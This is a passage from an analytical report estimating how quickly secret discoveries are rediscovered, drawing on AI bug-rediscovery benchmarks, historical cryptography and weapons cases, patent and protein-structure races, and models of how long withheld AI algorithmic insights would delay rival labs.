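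David and Gervais (2026) obtained much lower success rates in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*. They chose six flaws that public evidence links to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Three other models each made three attempts at every flaw, for a total of 18 attempts per model.

| Model | Successes in 18 attempts | Different target flaws found |
|---|---|---|
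| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 2 of 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (label uncertain) | 1 | 1 of 6 |
| Kimi K2 | 0 | 0 of 6 |

The label in the second row is uncertain because the paper's methods section gives the identifier of a Claude model from May 2025. The models often settled too early on other suspicious code in the same file. GPT-5.5 found one flaw in all three attempts and another in two of three, but never found the assigned flaw in the other four tasks, though it once reported one of those four while looking for a different flaw in the same file. If every attempt had the same chance of success, it would have found nearly four of the six flaws on average.

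Differences between the flaws probably explain much of the gap between the benchmarks. AISLE's system is related to the simple one that Simecek and colleagues used for testing, so this kind of search can find their 95 flaws. The six Mythos-linked flaws came from a stronger model and a much larger search. A flaw that takes an exceptional model to find may stay secret longer from people who have only ordinary models, at least until those models catch up.

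### Why these scores overstate success in an open search

Both benchmarks specify which files the model should examine. Simecek and colleagues name one to seven files for each flaw, and David and Gervais supply one or two. The researchers chose these files knowing where each flaw was. Someone searching for an unknown flaw has to decide which program to study and where in it to look.

A benchmark score is also a chance of success per attempt, not per year. To get a rediscovery rate, one can multiply three quantities:

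h = m × q × s,

where m is the number of attempts that all searchers make on the program each year, q is the chance that an attempt covers the right files, and s is the chance of recognising the flaw there. The benchmarks measure only s. Suppose searchers make 500 attempts a year, each on one of a program's 1,000 groups of files chosen at random, and s is 50%. The rate is then 0.25 a year, and the mean wait is four years, even though half the attempts on the right files succeed.

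A searcher with enough money can have the model examine every file instead of choosing among them. At the prices Simecek and colleagues paid, four passes of the best model over 1,000 groups of files would cost roughly $1,350. Checking the results is harder. Their models produced about two distinct findings per task, so a full search could yield around 2,000, most of them harmless or wrong. At half an hour each, checking them would take 1,000 hours. Knowing the right file is therefore less of an advantage if the searcher can check findings automatically.

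The scores may also be too high for other reasons. The 95 flaws were already public, so some of the models may have learned about them in training. Simecek and colleagues also relied on an automatic judge whose decisions no person had audited. However, they deliberately left out the strongest models, and David and Gervais strictly limited their models' time and tools. These restrictions may have made the scores too low, because a determined searcher would face neither.

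Cheap AI tools may affect m more than s. If ten times as many people searched the program in the example, the rate would rise from 0.25 to 2.5 a year and the mean wait would fall from four years to about five months. The increase would be smaller if the searchers all used the same model, because they would tend to miss the same flaws. Extra attempts would achieve little against flaws like the eleven that every model missed, until the models improved.

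## Evidence from secret inventions, weapons and scientific races

Most fields lack records comparable to the software industry's records of who found a flaw and when. The evidence on other discoveries comes from a few famous secrets whose dates later became public, a wartime programme that forced inventors to keep their work secret, and records of scientists and firms that finished the same work at almost the same time.

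### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Public-key cryptography lets two people communicate privately without first sharing a secret key. James Ellis of the British intelligence agency GCHQ wrote two papers on the idea in 1970, which the agency later released (The Aperiodical, *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis’s papers on public key cryptography*). On 20 November 1973, his colleague Clifford Cocks described a practical method in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*.

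Outside the agency, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman announced the RSA method in 1977. An O'Reilly textbook describes one of Cocks's systems as a variant of RSA.

The idea stayed secret for about six years, but the practical method for only about three and a half. Outsiders narrowed the gap because they took about one year to get from the idea to a method, while GCHQ took three or four. Ellis's idea was available to only a few people inside GCHQ, whereas any mathematician could work on Diffie and Hellman's.

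Very few outsiders had been looking for the idea itself. Besides Diffie and Hellman at Stanford, Ralph Merkle had begun similar work as a student at Berkeley. This is an unusually clear case of independent rediscovery. There is no sign that anything leaked from GCHQ before 1976, and Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie accepted the agency's claim to parallel invention.

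### Differential cryptanalysis at IBM

In the early 1970s an IBM team designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which became the most widely used civilian cipher. Don Coppersmith, a member of the team, later revealed that the team knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974, according to Biham and Shamir's *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*. This attack tracks how differences between pairs of messages change as a cipher scrambles them. IBM strengthened DES against the attack and kept the method secret. An encyclopedia article in the SolarSPELL digital library cites the journalist Steven Levy's account that the NSA had asked for this secrecy.

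Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, published the attack in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (1990), about 16 years after IBM found it. The design of DES had been public for most of that time, but no outsider seems to have worked out the attack from it. Biham and Shamir say a different cipher, FEAL, prompted the first version of their attack, and they thank two other researchers who carried out related attacks.

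Very few academics studied ciphers in 1974, but by about 1990 several people were working close to the discovery. The rediscovery rate was probably near zero at first and much higher by the end, so a constant rate estimated from the 16-year gap would be too high for the early years and too low for the later ones.

IBM may itself have rediscovered the attack. If the NSA already knew about it when it asked for secrecy, the secret lasted longer than 16 years.

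### The thermonuclear weapon

The United States carried out the first full thermonuclear test in November 1952. Four other countries followed, the last of them in 1968. (That makes five governments, one more than Bostrom and colleagues counted as knowing the secret before the late 1970s.)

The later countries' hydrogen bombs were less clearly independent discoveries than public-key cryptography. All these countries knew what they were looking for, because President Truman had announced the American programme in January 1950 and the tests proved that such a weapon was possible. Some also had more specific help. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union early American ideas, although these came before the design that worked. British scientists had worked on the wartime American atomic project, and French participants later said that a hint from a British official had confirmed which of their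 own ideas was right. Historians still argue about how much each country learned from the fallout of other countries' tests.

| Discovery | First, in secret | Later finder | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography | GCHQ, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | About 6 years |
| RSA-type method | GCHQ, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | About 3.5 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, 1974 | Biham and Shamir, July 1990 | About 16 years |
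| Thermonuclear weapon (test dates) | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 3 years |
| | | Britain, November 1957 | 5 years |
| | | China, June 1967 | 15 years |
| | | France, August 1968 | 16 years |

A test comes some time after the idea behind it. Historians usually date the key American idea to early 1951 and the Soviet one to early 1954, a gap of about three years, and the gap between the two countries' tests is about the same.

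China lacked the atomic bomb, a prerequisite for thermonuclear weapons, for most of its 15-year gap. It first tested an atomic bomb in October 1964 and a thermonuclear weapon only 32 months later. France took eight and a half years between the same two steps. Using the 15-year gap to estimate how long a country with atomic bombs needs to develop a thermonuclear weapon would greatly overestimate the time China took.

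### What a few famous cases can show

The first rediscovery took about 6 years for public-key cryptography, 16 for differential cryptanalysis and 3 for the thermonuclear weapon, an average of a little over 8. If these three cases were a random sample of secrets with the same constant rediscovery rate, the 95% confidence interval for the mean wait would run from about 3.5 to 40 years.

The known cases of rediscovered secrets are not a random sample of withheld discoveries, because we know about a case only if someone else made the same discovery and the first discoverer's date later came out. Until GCHQ began publishing its papers in December 1997, Diffie and Hellman's work on public-key cryptography looked like the original discovery. Secrets that nobody has rediscovered are mostly missing from the sample, as are those whose holders have never admitted to them.

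This can make secrets look much shorter-lived than they are. Suppose that 100 secrets each have a rediscovery rate of 0.05 a year, so the mean wait is 20 years. If historians learn only of those that someone rediscovers within 20 years, they will learn of about 63, with an average gap of 8.4 years. That is close to the average of the three famous cases, so those cases are compatible with a true mean of 20 years.

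There is also a bias in the other direction. If a second finder turns up after three weeks, people will probably remember the discovery as a tie instead of a secret. If the second finder also keeps quiet, there is no public date for the second discovery.

Some secrets stay out of the record for decades. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) mentions two American patent applications on cryptographic inventions that the government ordered kept secret during the Second World War and that remained secret until 2000.

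### Patents that the US government kept secret

Those two applications were part of a large programme. From July 1940, the US patent office could order applicants to keep an invention secret if publishing it might harm public safety or defence. It issued about 11,200 such orders during the war, covering roughly one application in 25, and cancelled nearly all that remained in November 1945. (The main exceptions were patents on atomic energy, which Gross leaves out.)

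Gross identified 8,475 of the secret applications in government archives, of which 6,353 had become patents by 1979. The comparison group includes 13,131 patents that officials reviewed for secrecy but decided not to restrict, and patents they never reviewed.

Officials chose the more important inventions for secrecy, so simply comparing secret patents with others would be misleading. But the secrecy orders ended together, so an invention from 1940 typically stayed secret for much longer than one from early 1945. Secrecy delayed the patent on a 1940 application by about two and a half years, and on a 1943 application by less than a year. Gross used this variation by comparing secret patents with others of the same type and year, then checking whether the difference changed as the period of secrecy got shorter.

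Longer secrecy reduced later citations to patents from firms and inventors outside the government's wartime research programme. Relative to comparable patents, their secret patents from 1945 were 13 percentage points more likely than those from 1940 to receive at least one citation from a later patent. The effect was strongest for citations from patents filed three to four years later and then faded. Long secrecy seems to have prevented a round of follow-on work, but people did not permanently forget these inventions. Gross found no such effect for contractors in the wartime programme, who could get permission to share secret inventions with one another.

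The orders also seem to have kept the technology out of public view. Gross traced 1,143 word stems that first appeared in patent titles during the war. From 1945, stems from secret patents became more common in other patents and in books, relative to stems from patents that were never secret. There had been no such difference before. Chemical terms from secret patents were almost absent from Du Pont's product catalogues in 1944 and 1946, but not in 1949.

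The study measures the slowdown in follow-on work, not the time to rediscovery. The government chose the date when most of the secrets ended, so it does not depend on how close rivals were. If a second inventor had applied to patent the same thing during the war, the office would probably have made that application secret too. A rediscoverer could also have used a different word for the invention. The results are more useful for estimating the benefits that secrecy delays than for estimating a rediscovery rate.

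Peacetime evidence also suggests that earlier disclosure speeds follow-on work. A US law that took effect in late 2000 required the patent office to publish most applications after 18 months, which shortened the average period of secrecy by about two years. *Patent Publication and Technology Spillovers* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2018) studied a million patents from the three years before and after the change. The average time until later patents cited them fell by 12% to 20%.

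### Scientists who finish at almost the same time

Structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, deposit a structure in a shared database before publishing it. The database keeps the structure hidden until publication, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used these records to identify races in which a second team had deposited the same or a very similar protein before the first team's result became public. They found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects.

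In these races, the second result came out an average of 0.36 years, or a little over four months, after the first. A long gap is almost impossible because, by definition, the second team must already have finished when the first result appears, and the database releases every structure within a year of its deposit. Hill and Stein also left out results released less than two weeks apart.

The gap also depends on which dates one compares. In one race, a team at the University of California, Irvine, deposited its structure a week before a team at Leiden University, but the database released the two results nine weeks apart. The Irvine team won, although the Leiden team had collected its data seven months earlier.

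Hill and Stein also studied teams that had collected data but not yet deposited a structure when a rival published. Their results came out an average of 2.13 years after the rival's. This is not how long they would have taken if the rival had kept quiet, because they could read the winning paper, and many used its structure to help solve their own. They also tended to broaden their projects, which took longer but gave them something new to publish.

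An estimate of how long a finished structure would stay undiscovered has to include the projects that had no rival. Hill and Stein estimate that a team has about a 3% chance of losing the race after it submits its paper and before the paper is published. If publication takes four months, the hazard rate is 0.09 a year and the mean wait is 11 years, about 30 times the average gap in the races.

The 3% chance is probably too low for new discoveries, because the database includes many studies of proteins whose structures were already public. If only a quarter of the projects were real attempts at a first structure, for example, the chance would be 12%, the rate 0.38 a year and the mean wait 2.6 years.

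Scientists greatly overestimate the risk of being beaten. The 822 structural biologists who answered a survey by Hill and Stein put the chance of being beaten between submission and publication at 27% on average. A discoverer who relies on a feeling that rivals are close may therefore expect rediscovery too soon. Being beaten also did less harm than they expected. The second paper received 44% of the two papers' combined citations, so a scientist has some reason to carry on even when someone else may already have finished.

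### Rival patent applications

Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, searched patent office records for US applications in which an examiner had rejected a claim because an earlier application already contained it. They counted the pair as a race if the second applicant had filed within 18 months of the first, before the patent office would normally have published the earlier application. By this measure, 10% to 11% of patents were in races.

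The table converts these shares into rough rediscovery rates, assuming that half of the patents in races came first and that the rate is constant over the 18 months.

| Field | Share of patents in races | Implied rediscovery rate per year | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 15.7% | 0.054 | 18 years |
| Communications | 13% | 0.045 | 22 years |
| Semiconductors | 10.1% | 0.035 | 29 years |
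| Biotechnology | 4.9% | 0.017 | 60 years |

The true rates could be higher, because the data leave out inventors who choose secrecy over a patent, firms that drop out before applying, and applications that firms abandon before publication. The rates could also be lower, because two applications can share a claim without describing the same discovery. In one of Thompson and Kuhn's examples, two makers of heart devices filed eight months apart to protect ways of detecting cardiac events, but one patent was about nerve signals and the other about telling nearby electrical signals from distant ones. Two thirds of the losers in the observed races still got a patent, usually a narrower one.

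Marx (2019), commenting on the study at a conference, said that 10% to 11% is a lot of twins, and pointed to research on about 1,200 decisions in interference proceedings, which the US patent office used to decide which of two applicants had invented something first. These proceedings are a stricter test of whether two parties made the same invention, but they miss many cases. Thompson and Kuhn cite a patent lawyer's estimate that fewer than 1% of applications ended up in one, and note that a proceeding typically cost more than $650,000 in legal fees. Many second applicants presumably gave up instead.

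### Why known goals lead to shorter gaps

A structural biologist knows which protein to study and roughly how to study it, since researchers solve 91% of structures with the same technique, X-ray crystallography. Competing teams can therefore start at about the same time and follow similar steps, which tends to bring their finishing dates closer together, as in the staged races described earlier.

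Diffie and Hellman had no such target. Most people assumed that private communication required a shared secret key, and part of the discovery was that it did not. If few people think of a question, even a fairly easy answer can stay secret for years.

Patent-race models predict that more valuable goals attract more searchers and make them work faster, and Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom* predicts the same for science. Kellogg Insight (2025) reports that teams studying the most competitive proteins deposited their results two months sooner than teams studying lower-priority ones. A field's average rate therefore probably understates the rate for its most sought-after discoveries.

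### Choosing a comparison class

Anyone estimating a secret's rediscovery rate has to decide which past discoveries it resembles. The table gives rough starting rates for several kinds of secret, including the software flaws that Ablon and Bogart studied.

| Kind of secret | Closest comparison | Rough rate per year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| An idea that few people are looking for | Public-key cryptography and differential cryptanalysis | 0.09 or lower | Two cases, both chosen because someone rediscovered them |
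| A known but very expensive goal | First rival to test a thermonuclear weapon | 0.3 | One case, with some leaks |
| A known target and widely shared methods | Protein structures | 0.09 to 0.4 | Unclear how many projects were attempts at a first structure |
| A typical patentable invention | Patent races | 0.02 to 0.05 | Overlapping claims may not mean the same discovery |
| A software flaw held by a skilled group | RAND's private stockpile | 0.15 | Counts public disclosures, not all rediscoveries |

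The uncertainty within a row can be as large as the difference between rows, so the exact figures matter less than the reasons for choosing a row. The most useful things to find out are whether others know the goal, whether they have the tools to reach it, and how many are trying. The subject area is a poor guide. GCHQ's idea and a flaw in a widely used encryption program both belong to cryptography, but many more people look for such a flaw than were looking for GCHQ's idea.

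A secret can also move from one class to another, for example when an announcement gives outsiders a known target. If the rate then rises from 0.09 to 0.4 a year, the chance of rediscovery within five years goes from 36% to 86%.

If two classes seem equally suitable, one should average the probabilities they give, not their rates. Suppose a secret is equally likely to have a rediscovery rate of 0.05 or 0.4 a year. Its chance of lasting ten years is 61% at the lower rate and 2% at the higher, so the overall chance is 31%. Using the average rate of 0.225 would give only 11%.

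## How long withholding an AI insight would delay rivals

### The shelf life of an algorithmic insight

An algorithmic insight is a technique or design knowledge that makes AI systems better or cheaper to build or run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues divide such insights into three groups. Some, such as a new architecture, improve a model before or during its main training. Others, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, are applied after the main training. The rest make a finished model faster, cheaper or more capable in use. Trained models, data and computing power do not count as insights.

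An insight's shelf life is how long it stays valuable to the company that holds it. It ends when something better replaces the insight or when another party finds it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that some insights give an advantage for only weeks and others might for years, but they do not estimate a rate. They also see little connection between an insight's value and how easy it is to protect. Experts at their workshop thought that even the idea behind the transformer, the architecture of most current language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

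Buck and Anders give one of the few numerical guesses in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a May 2026 post from the AI safety group Redwood Research. Buck guesses that joining a leading AI company would be about as useful to a well-connected outside researcher as seeing 2.5 months into the future. The median guess among the AI company staff Buck asked was similar.

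The guess covers everything an employee might learn that helps make AI safer, and Buck considers algorithms the least important part of that. It also counts anything outsiders learn, however they learn it, including from the company's own announcements. It is therefore not an estimate of the rediscovery rate, but it suggests that much inside information soon gets out.

According to Buck and Anders, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI already knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which relate a model's best size to the available computing power, before Google DeepMind published them. But Buck has heard that when OpenAI was keeping quiet about training models to reason, it wrongly assumed that other companies knew the method too. The structural biologists Hill and Stein surveyed similarly overestimated how close their rivals were.

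### Reasoning models from 2023 to 2025

Reasoning models, which work through a long series of intermediate steps before answering, are the best-documented recent case of an AI insight that one company kept secret and others later used.

| Date | Event | Months since the first report |
|---|---|---|
| 23 November 2023 | Reuters reports a secret OpenAI breakthrough | 0 |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases an early version of o1 | 9.7 |
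| November 2024 | DeepSeek releases a preview of a smaller reasoning model | About 12 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 | 13.9 |
| 22 January 2025 | Moonshot's Kimi team publishes a paper on k1.5 | 14.0 |

The first public sign of OpenAI's Q* project was Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023), which described a letter from OpenAI staff to the company's board. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"* notes that a source told another outlet the board never received the letter. The project's existence is less doubtful, since OpenAI acknowledged it in an internal email, according to Fortune (2023). Buck and Anders treat Q* as an early stage of o1.

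For nearly ten months after that report, no other company released a comparable model. This observation is censored because OpenAI ended the secret itself. If six rivals each had an illustrative rediscovery rate of 0.15 a year, the chance that none of them succeeded in that time would be 48%. At 0.5 a year each, the chance would be 9%. The lack of a comparable release is therefore some evidence against very fast rediscovery, but a rival that found the method in the summer of 2024 might not have had a product ready by September.

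After the release, rivals could draw on OpenAI's disclosures as well as their own research. OpenAI explained in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to improve the model's chain of thought, and that performance kept improving with more training and more time to think. Rivals therefore knew that the approach worked and roughly where to look. But OpenAI hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

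DeepSeek released R1 4.3 months after OpenAI announced o1. Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* calls R1 a true replication of o1. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* reports that R1 beat o1 on 5 of 11 benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests. If a training run takes about three months, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) assumes, a laboratory that started from nothing on the day of the announcement would have had less than six weeks to work out the method. DeepSeek's preview in November makes it more likely that the company already had related work under way. Two days after R1, *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, Du and colleagues, 2025) described another reasoning model. Such a small gap fits a shared cause, such as OpenAI's hint, better than two unrelated discoveries.

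DeepSeek may also have copied from OpenAI. In January 2025 David Sacks, the US government's adviser on AI, said there was substantial evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a technique called distillation, but Fortune (2025) reports that he gave no details. DeepSeek later told the reviewers of its *Nature* paper that it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, though the underlying model's training data included web pages with some AI-written text. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that one reviewer, Lewis Tunstall, could not rule out copying but said other laboratories' replications suggested the method worked without it.

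The case therefore shows how fast rivals can follow a hint, but gives little evidence of how long they would have taken without one. In a similar example from Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

If OpenAI had made the same announcement in November 2023, and DeepSeek had again taken 4.3 months, R1 would have appeared around the start of April 2024. By this rough estimate, OpenAI's silence delayed DeepSeek by 9.7 months. The true delay was probably shorter. Q* could reportedly do only basic mathematics in 2023, so OpenAI may not have had the full method to announce. Rivals also had weaker models to apply it to at the time.

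### A follower that learns from the leader

Gan models a steady flow of knowledge instead of a single insight. In the simplest version, the follower gains a fixed amount of capability, a, from its own research each month, and closes a share δ of the remaining gap by learning from the leader. If the leader halts when the gap is G, the follower catches up after

ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

months. In the illustrative scenario from the first section, with a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up, δ is 10.6% a month. (That scenario also lets research speed up over time.)

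Gan took the lag and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calculated that both could be true only if diffusion from the leader supplied 81% of the follower's initial progress. In the simplest version of the calculation, that share would be 94% for a four-month lag and 58% for an eight-month lag.

Halving the diffusion rate would lengthen the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Ending diffusion would lengthen it to about 20 months, according to Gan's equations. A leader that kept everything secret would gain only about eight months, because the follower's own research accelerates as its computing power grows.

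Secrecy delays a rival even less if the rival has as much computing power as the leader. In Gan's model, such a rival starting six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months without learning anything from the leader.

Gan's diffusion rate can also be read as a hazard rate. If the leader's knowledge consisted of many small insights, and each passed to the follower at a constant rate of 1.28 a year, the gap would shrink by 10.6% a month from diffusion alone. An insight would reach the follower after 9.4 months on average. That average includes insights that the leader publishes or reveals through its products, so it is probably too short for one that the leader is trying to hide.

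### An estimate from separate routes

The routes out of secrecy can also be estimated one at a time. Suppose six rivals are close enough to the frontier to make the discovery, and each has an illustrative rediscovery rate of 0.15 a year. Suppose that leaks and theft add 0.3 a year, and that inference from the holder's products adds 0.2. The total is

6 × 0.15 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.4 a year,

so the mean wait until the first outsider has the insight is 12/1.4, or 8.6 months. The median is 5.9 months, and there is a 25% chance that the secret lasts a year.

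Rediscovery accounts for nearly two thirds of the total, so preventing every leak would lengthen the mean wait by only 2.3 months, to 10.9.

The combined rediscovery rate of 0.9 a year is higher than any of the starting rates in the previous section's table, which range from about 0.02 to 0.4. There is reason to expect a high rate, because AI companies spend heavily on similar problems, hire from one another and start from the same published research. At least three of them had the Chinchilla result before it was public. But if the rate were 0.4, the mean wait would be 13 months, and if it were 0.09, as for an idea that few people are looking for, 20 months.

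The delay is somewhat shorter than the wait, because rivals would also need time to absorb a published insight. If they need the same time, A years, after a leak or a revealing product, the mean delay for the first rival is

exp(−0.9A) / 1.4.

The exponent contains only the rediscovery rate, because a rival that finds the insight itself has nothing to absorb. With two months of absorption the mean delay is 7.4 months. With seven months, the time the academics took with AlphaFold 2, it is 5.1. (Everyone also needs a training run to turn the insight into a finished model, but that takes the same time in both worlds and cancels out.)

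A particular rival would take longer on average to obtain the insight than the first of the six to do so. Suppose leaks are divided equally among the six, so that each receives one at a rate of 0.05 a year, and a revealing product informs all of them at once. A particular rival then obtains the insight directly at a rate of 0.15 + 0.05 + 0.2, or 0.4 a year, which gives a mean wait of 30 months. If each of the other five has a 50% chance of publishing the insight immediately after obtaining it, that mean wait falls to 14 months. A company worried about one competitor therefore needs to know how likely the others are to publish.

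### How much each input matters

The table changes one illustrative input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input (starting value) | Low value | Mean wait | High value | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rivals (6) | 3 | 12.6 months | 12 | 5.2 months |
| Rediscovery rate per rival (0.15 a year) | 0.05 | 15.0 months | 0.5 | 3.4 months |
| Leaks and theft (0.3 a year) | 0 | 10.9 months | 1 | 5.7 months |
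| Inference from products (0.2 a year) | 0 | 10.0 months | 1 | 5.5 months |

A reasonable range for the mean wait is therefore about 3 to 15 months. The wait depends most on the rediscovery rate per rival, which is also the hardest input to observe. The mean wait would be 6.7 years if all four inputs took their low values, and about six weeks if they all took their high values. This roughly matches the range of weeks to years that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe.

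The rate at which rivals infer an insight from products depends on how visible the insight is. Reasoning models were easy to notice, so a rate of 3 a year might suit them better than 0.2. The mean wait would then be 2.9 months if the company released a product at once and 6.1 months if it held the product back for six months. For the less visible insight in the original example, the same six-month delay would add a little under three weeks to the mean wait. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds a related effect in its model of AI firms, where a longer lag before deployment lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

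A constant rate may describe AI research poorly. Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, examined how often new attempts beat the previous record in nine fields, including 385 AI tasks and 10,439 algorithms. New records came in bursts with long gaps between them, and the longer a field had gone without a record, the longer it tended to wait for the next. In the model Yin and Wang fit to this pattern, the median further wait roughly equals the time since the last record.

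The pattern suggests that an AI secret is more likely to end very soon, or to last very long, than the 8.6-month average implies, though the pattern describes new records rather than rediscoveries. Uncertainty about how hard the insight is to find also makes a very long wait more likely. Yin and Wang measure waits in attempts, not months. If searchers made 1,000 attempts in a secret's first year without success and then made 10,000 a year, a median further wait of 1,000 attempts would take only five weeks.

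### Delaying an insight and delaying a capability

A rival without the insight can often reach the same capability by other means, most simply by using more computing power. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the computing power used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year. If an insight cuts the computing power needed for a given result by a factor s, and a rival's computing power grows by a factor g each year, the rival makes up for the missing insight after

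12 × ln s / ln g

months. With a twofold saving and fivefold growth, that is 5.2 months.

Other algorithmic progress shortens the delay further. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate this progress at about threefold a year, so a rival that keeps up with the rest of the field gains a factor of 15 a year in total. At that rate, it makes up for a twofold saving in 3.1 months, even if it never finds the insight.

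The last column of the next table accounts for the chance that a rival obtains the insight before making up the difference. It uses the illustrative total rate of 1.4 a year and the fifteenfold growth.

| Saving in computing power | Time to make it up at fivefold growth | At fifteenfold growth | Mean delay to the capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% more efficient | 0.7 months | 0.4 months | 0.4 months |
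| Twofold | 5.2 months | 3.1 months | 2.6 months |
| Tenfold | 17.2 months | 10.2 months | 6.0 months |

If an insight gives a twofold saving, keeping it secret for an average of 8.6 months delays rivals in reaching the capability by less than three months. Keeping a small improvement secret delays rivals very little, no matter how long the secret lasts.

The delay is longer for rivals whose resources grow slowly. A rival whose computing power grows threefold a year, with no other progress, would need 7.6 months to make up a twofold saving. But a rival with spare computing power could make its next training run twice as large, and pay more instead of waiting.

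Some insights have no such substitute. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argued that laboratories would run out of useful training data, and that even a much larger training run would then not produce a better model without a new method. If a capability required an insight in this way, rivals would lack the capability for as long as they lacked the insight. Aschenbrenner expected American companies' combined secrets to be worth 10 to 100 times as much computing power to a rival. If the rival's computing power grew fivefold a year, it would take 17 to 34 months to make up that difference.

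The rival can also copy the capability without learning the insight. If a company sells access to a model, others can collect its answers and train on them, which is called distillation. Epoch AI guesses from patchy evidence that this lets companies approach the leaders' broad capabilities with several times less computing power. That could cancel out a twofold saving. Epoch AI estimates that distilling DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and that the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from conversations with Anthropic's Claude.

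Distillation also makes the gap between companies' models a bad measure of how fast insights spread. Buck and Anders point out that developers of openly released models probably distil a great deal, so these developers' algorithms may be further behind than their models' abilities suggest. A rival that matches the leader's model through distillation may still lack the insight, and will then need to distil the leader's next model too to keep up. A rival that has the insight can use it in every later model.

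### AI systems as additional searchers

AI systems now do part of the research that could lead to a rediscovery. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) reports that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from high-level instructions while a person supervised. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work but did none of it entirely alone.

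To produce these percentages, Anthropic drew up a list of tasks from about 15,000 examples in its internal records, had its own model Claude investigate how staff carried out each one, and had a separate Claude model grade the level of automation. The percentages measure how much of the work AI does, and research may not speed up in proportion. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs of R&D Acceleration* (2026), Anthropic judged in its August risk report that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

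Outsiders can check little of this. The evaluation group METR examined the speed-up with access to internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently thinks at least some facts about its research methods would stay undiscovered by rivals long enough to be worth withholding.

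If AI doubled the speed of research at all six rivals, and this doubled each one's rediscovery rate from 0.15 to 0.3 a year, the mean wait for the first outsider to find the insight would fall from 8.6 months to 5.2. Anthropic's speed-up was still below twofold in August, so the effect so far is probably smaller, and the guess of 0.15 may already include some of it. If the rivals' rates instead started at 0.15 and doubled every year, the median wait would fall only from 5.9 months to 5.4, but the chance that the secret lasts two years would drop from 6% to under 1%. As in the earlier calculations with rising rates, this growth mainly reduces the chance of a long delay.

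A shorter delay can still be worth more if research is faster. At double speed, a company does as much research in 5.2 months as it used to do in 10.4, which is more than it did during the original 8.6-month delay. This is because doubling the speed of research does not double the rate of leaks. Buck and Anders similarly warn that two months of inside knowledge could matter far more during very rapid AI progress, and they expect a company well ahead of its rivals to also release less.

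As with software flaws, customers who use the same AI model as the discoverer may find the same insight. If the discoverer keeps the model to itself, the rediscovery date may depend mostly on when a rival builds an equally good model, as with the cryptographic weaknesses. Epoch AI expects the companies with the most computing power to gain most from AI systems that do research, because they can run more copies of the best ones. Fewer rivals could then be able to make a given discovery, even as those that remain work faster.

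### What secrecy costs the company that keeps the secret

Researchers who cannot talk freely to colleagues make slower progress. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five levels of security for insights and expect the lowest two to impose little burden. The highest two could require isolated and shielded buildings, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. They expect such measures to disrupt work more when protecting insights than when protecting trained models, because a company can lock a model in one place, while its insights exist in conversations, documents and people's memories. They do not estimate how much the measures would slow research.

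Aschenbrenner thought a 10% slowdown was worth accepting because a country that progresses at 90% of the normal speed and keeps its advantage is better off than one whose rivals steal everything at once. Whether he is right depends on how fast secrets would otherwise leak.

Suppose a company finds 10 insights a year, each of which makes its models 10% more efficient and stays exclusive until an outsider has it. With the illustrative loss rate of 1.4 a year, the company has 10/1.4, or about 7, exclusive insights at any time. Together they nearly halve the computing power its models need, which gives the company a lead of 5.1 months if computing power grows fivefold a year. Stopping all leaks without slowing research would raise the number of exclusive insights to 9 and the lead to 6.5 months. If the security measures also slowed discovery by 10%, the lead would be 5.8 months, still longer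 than the original 5.1.

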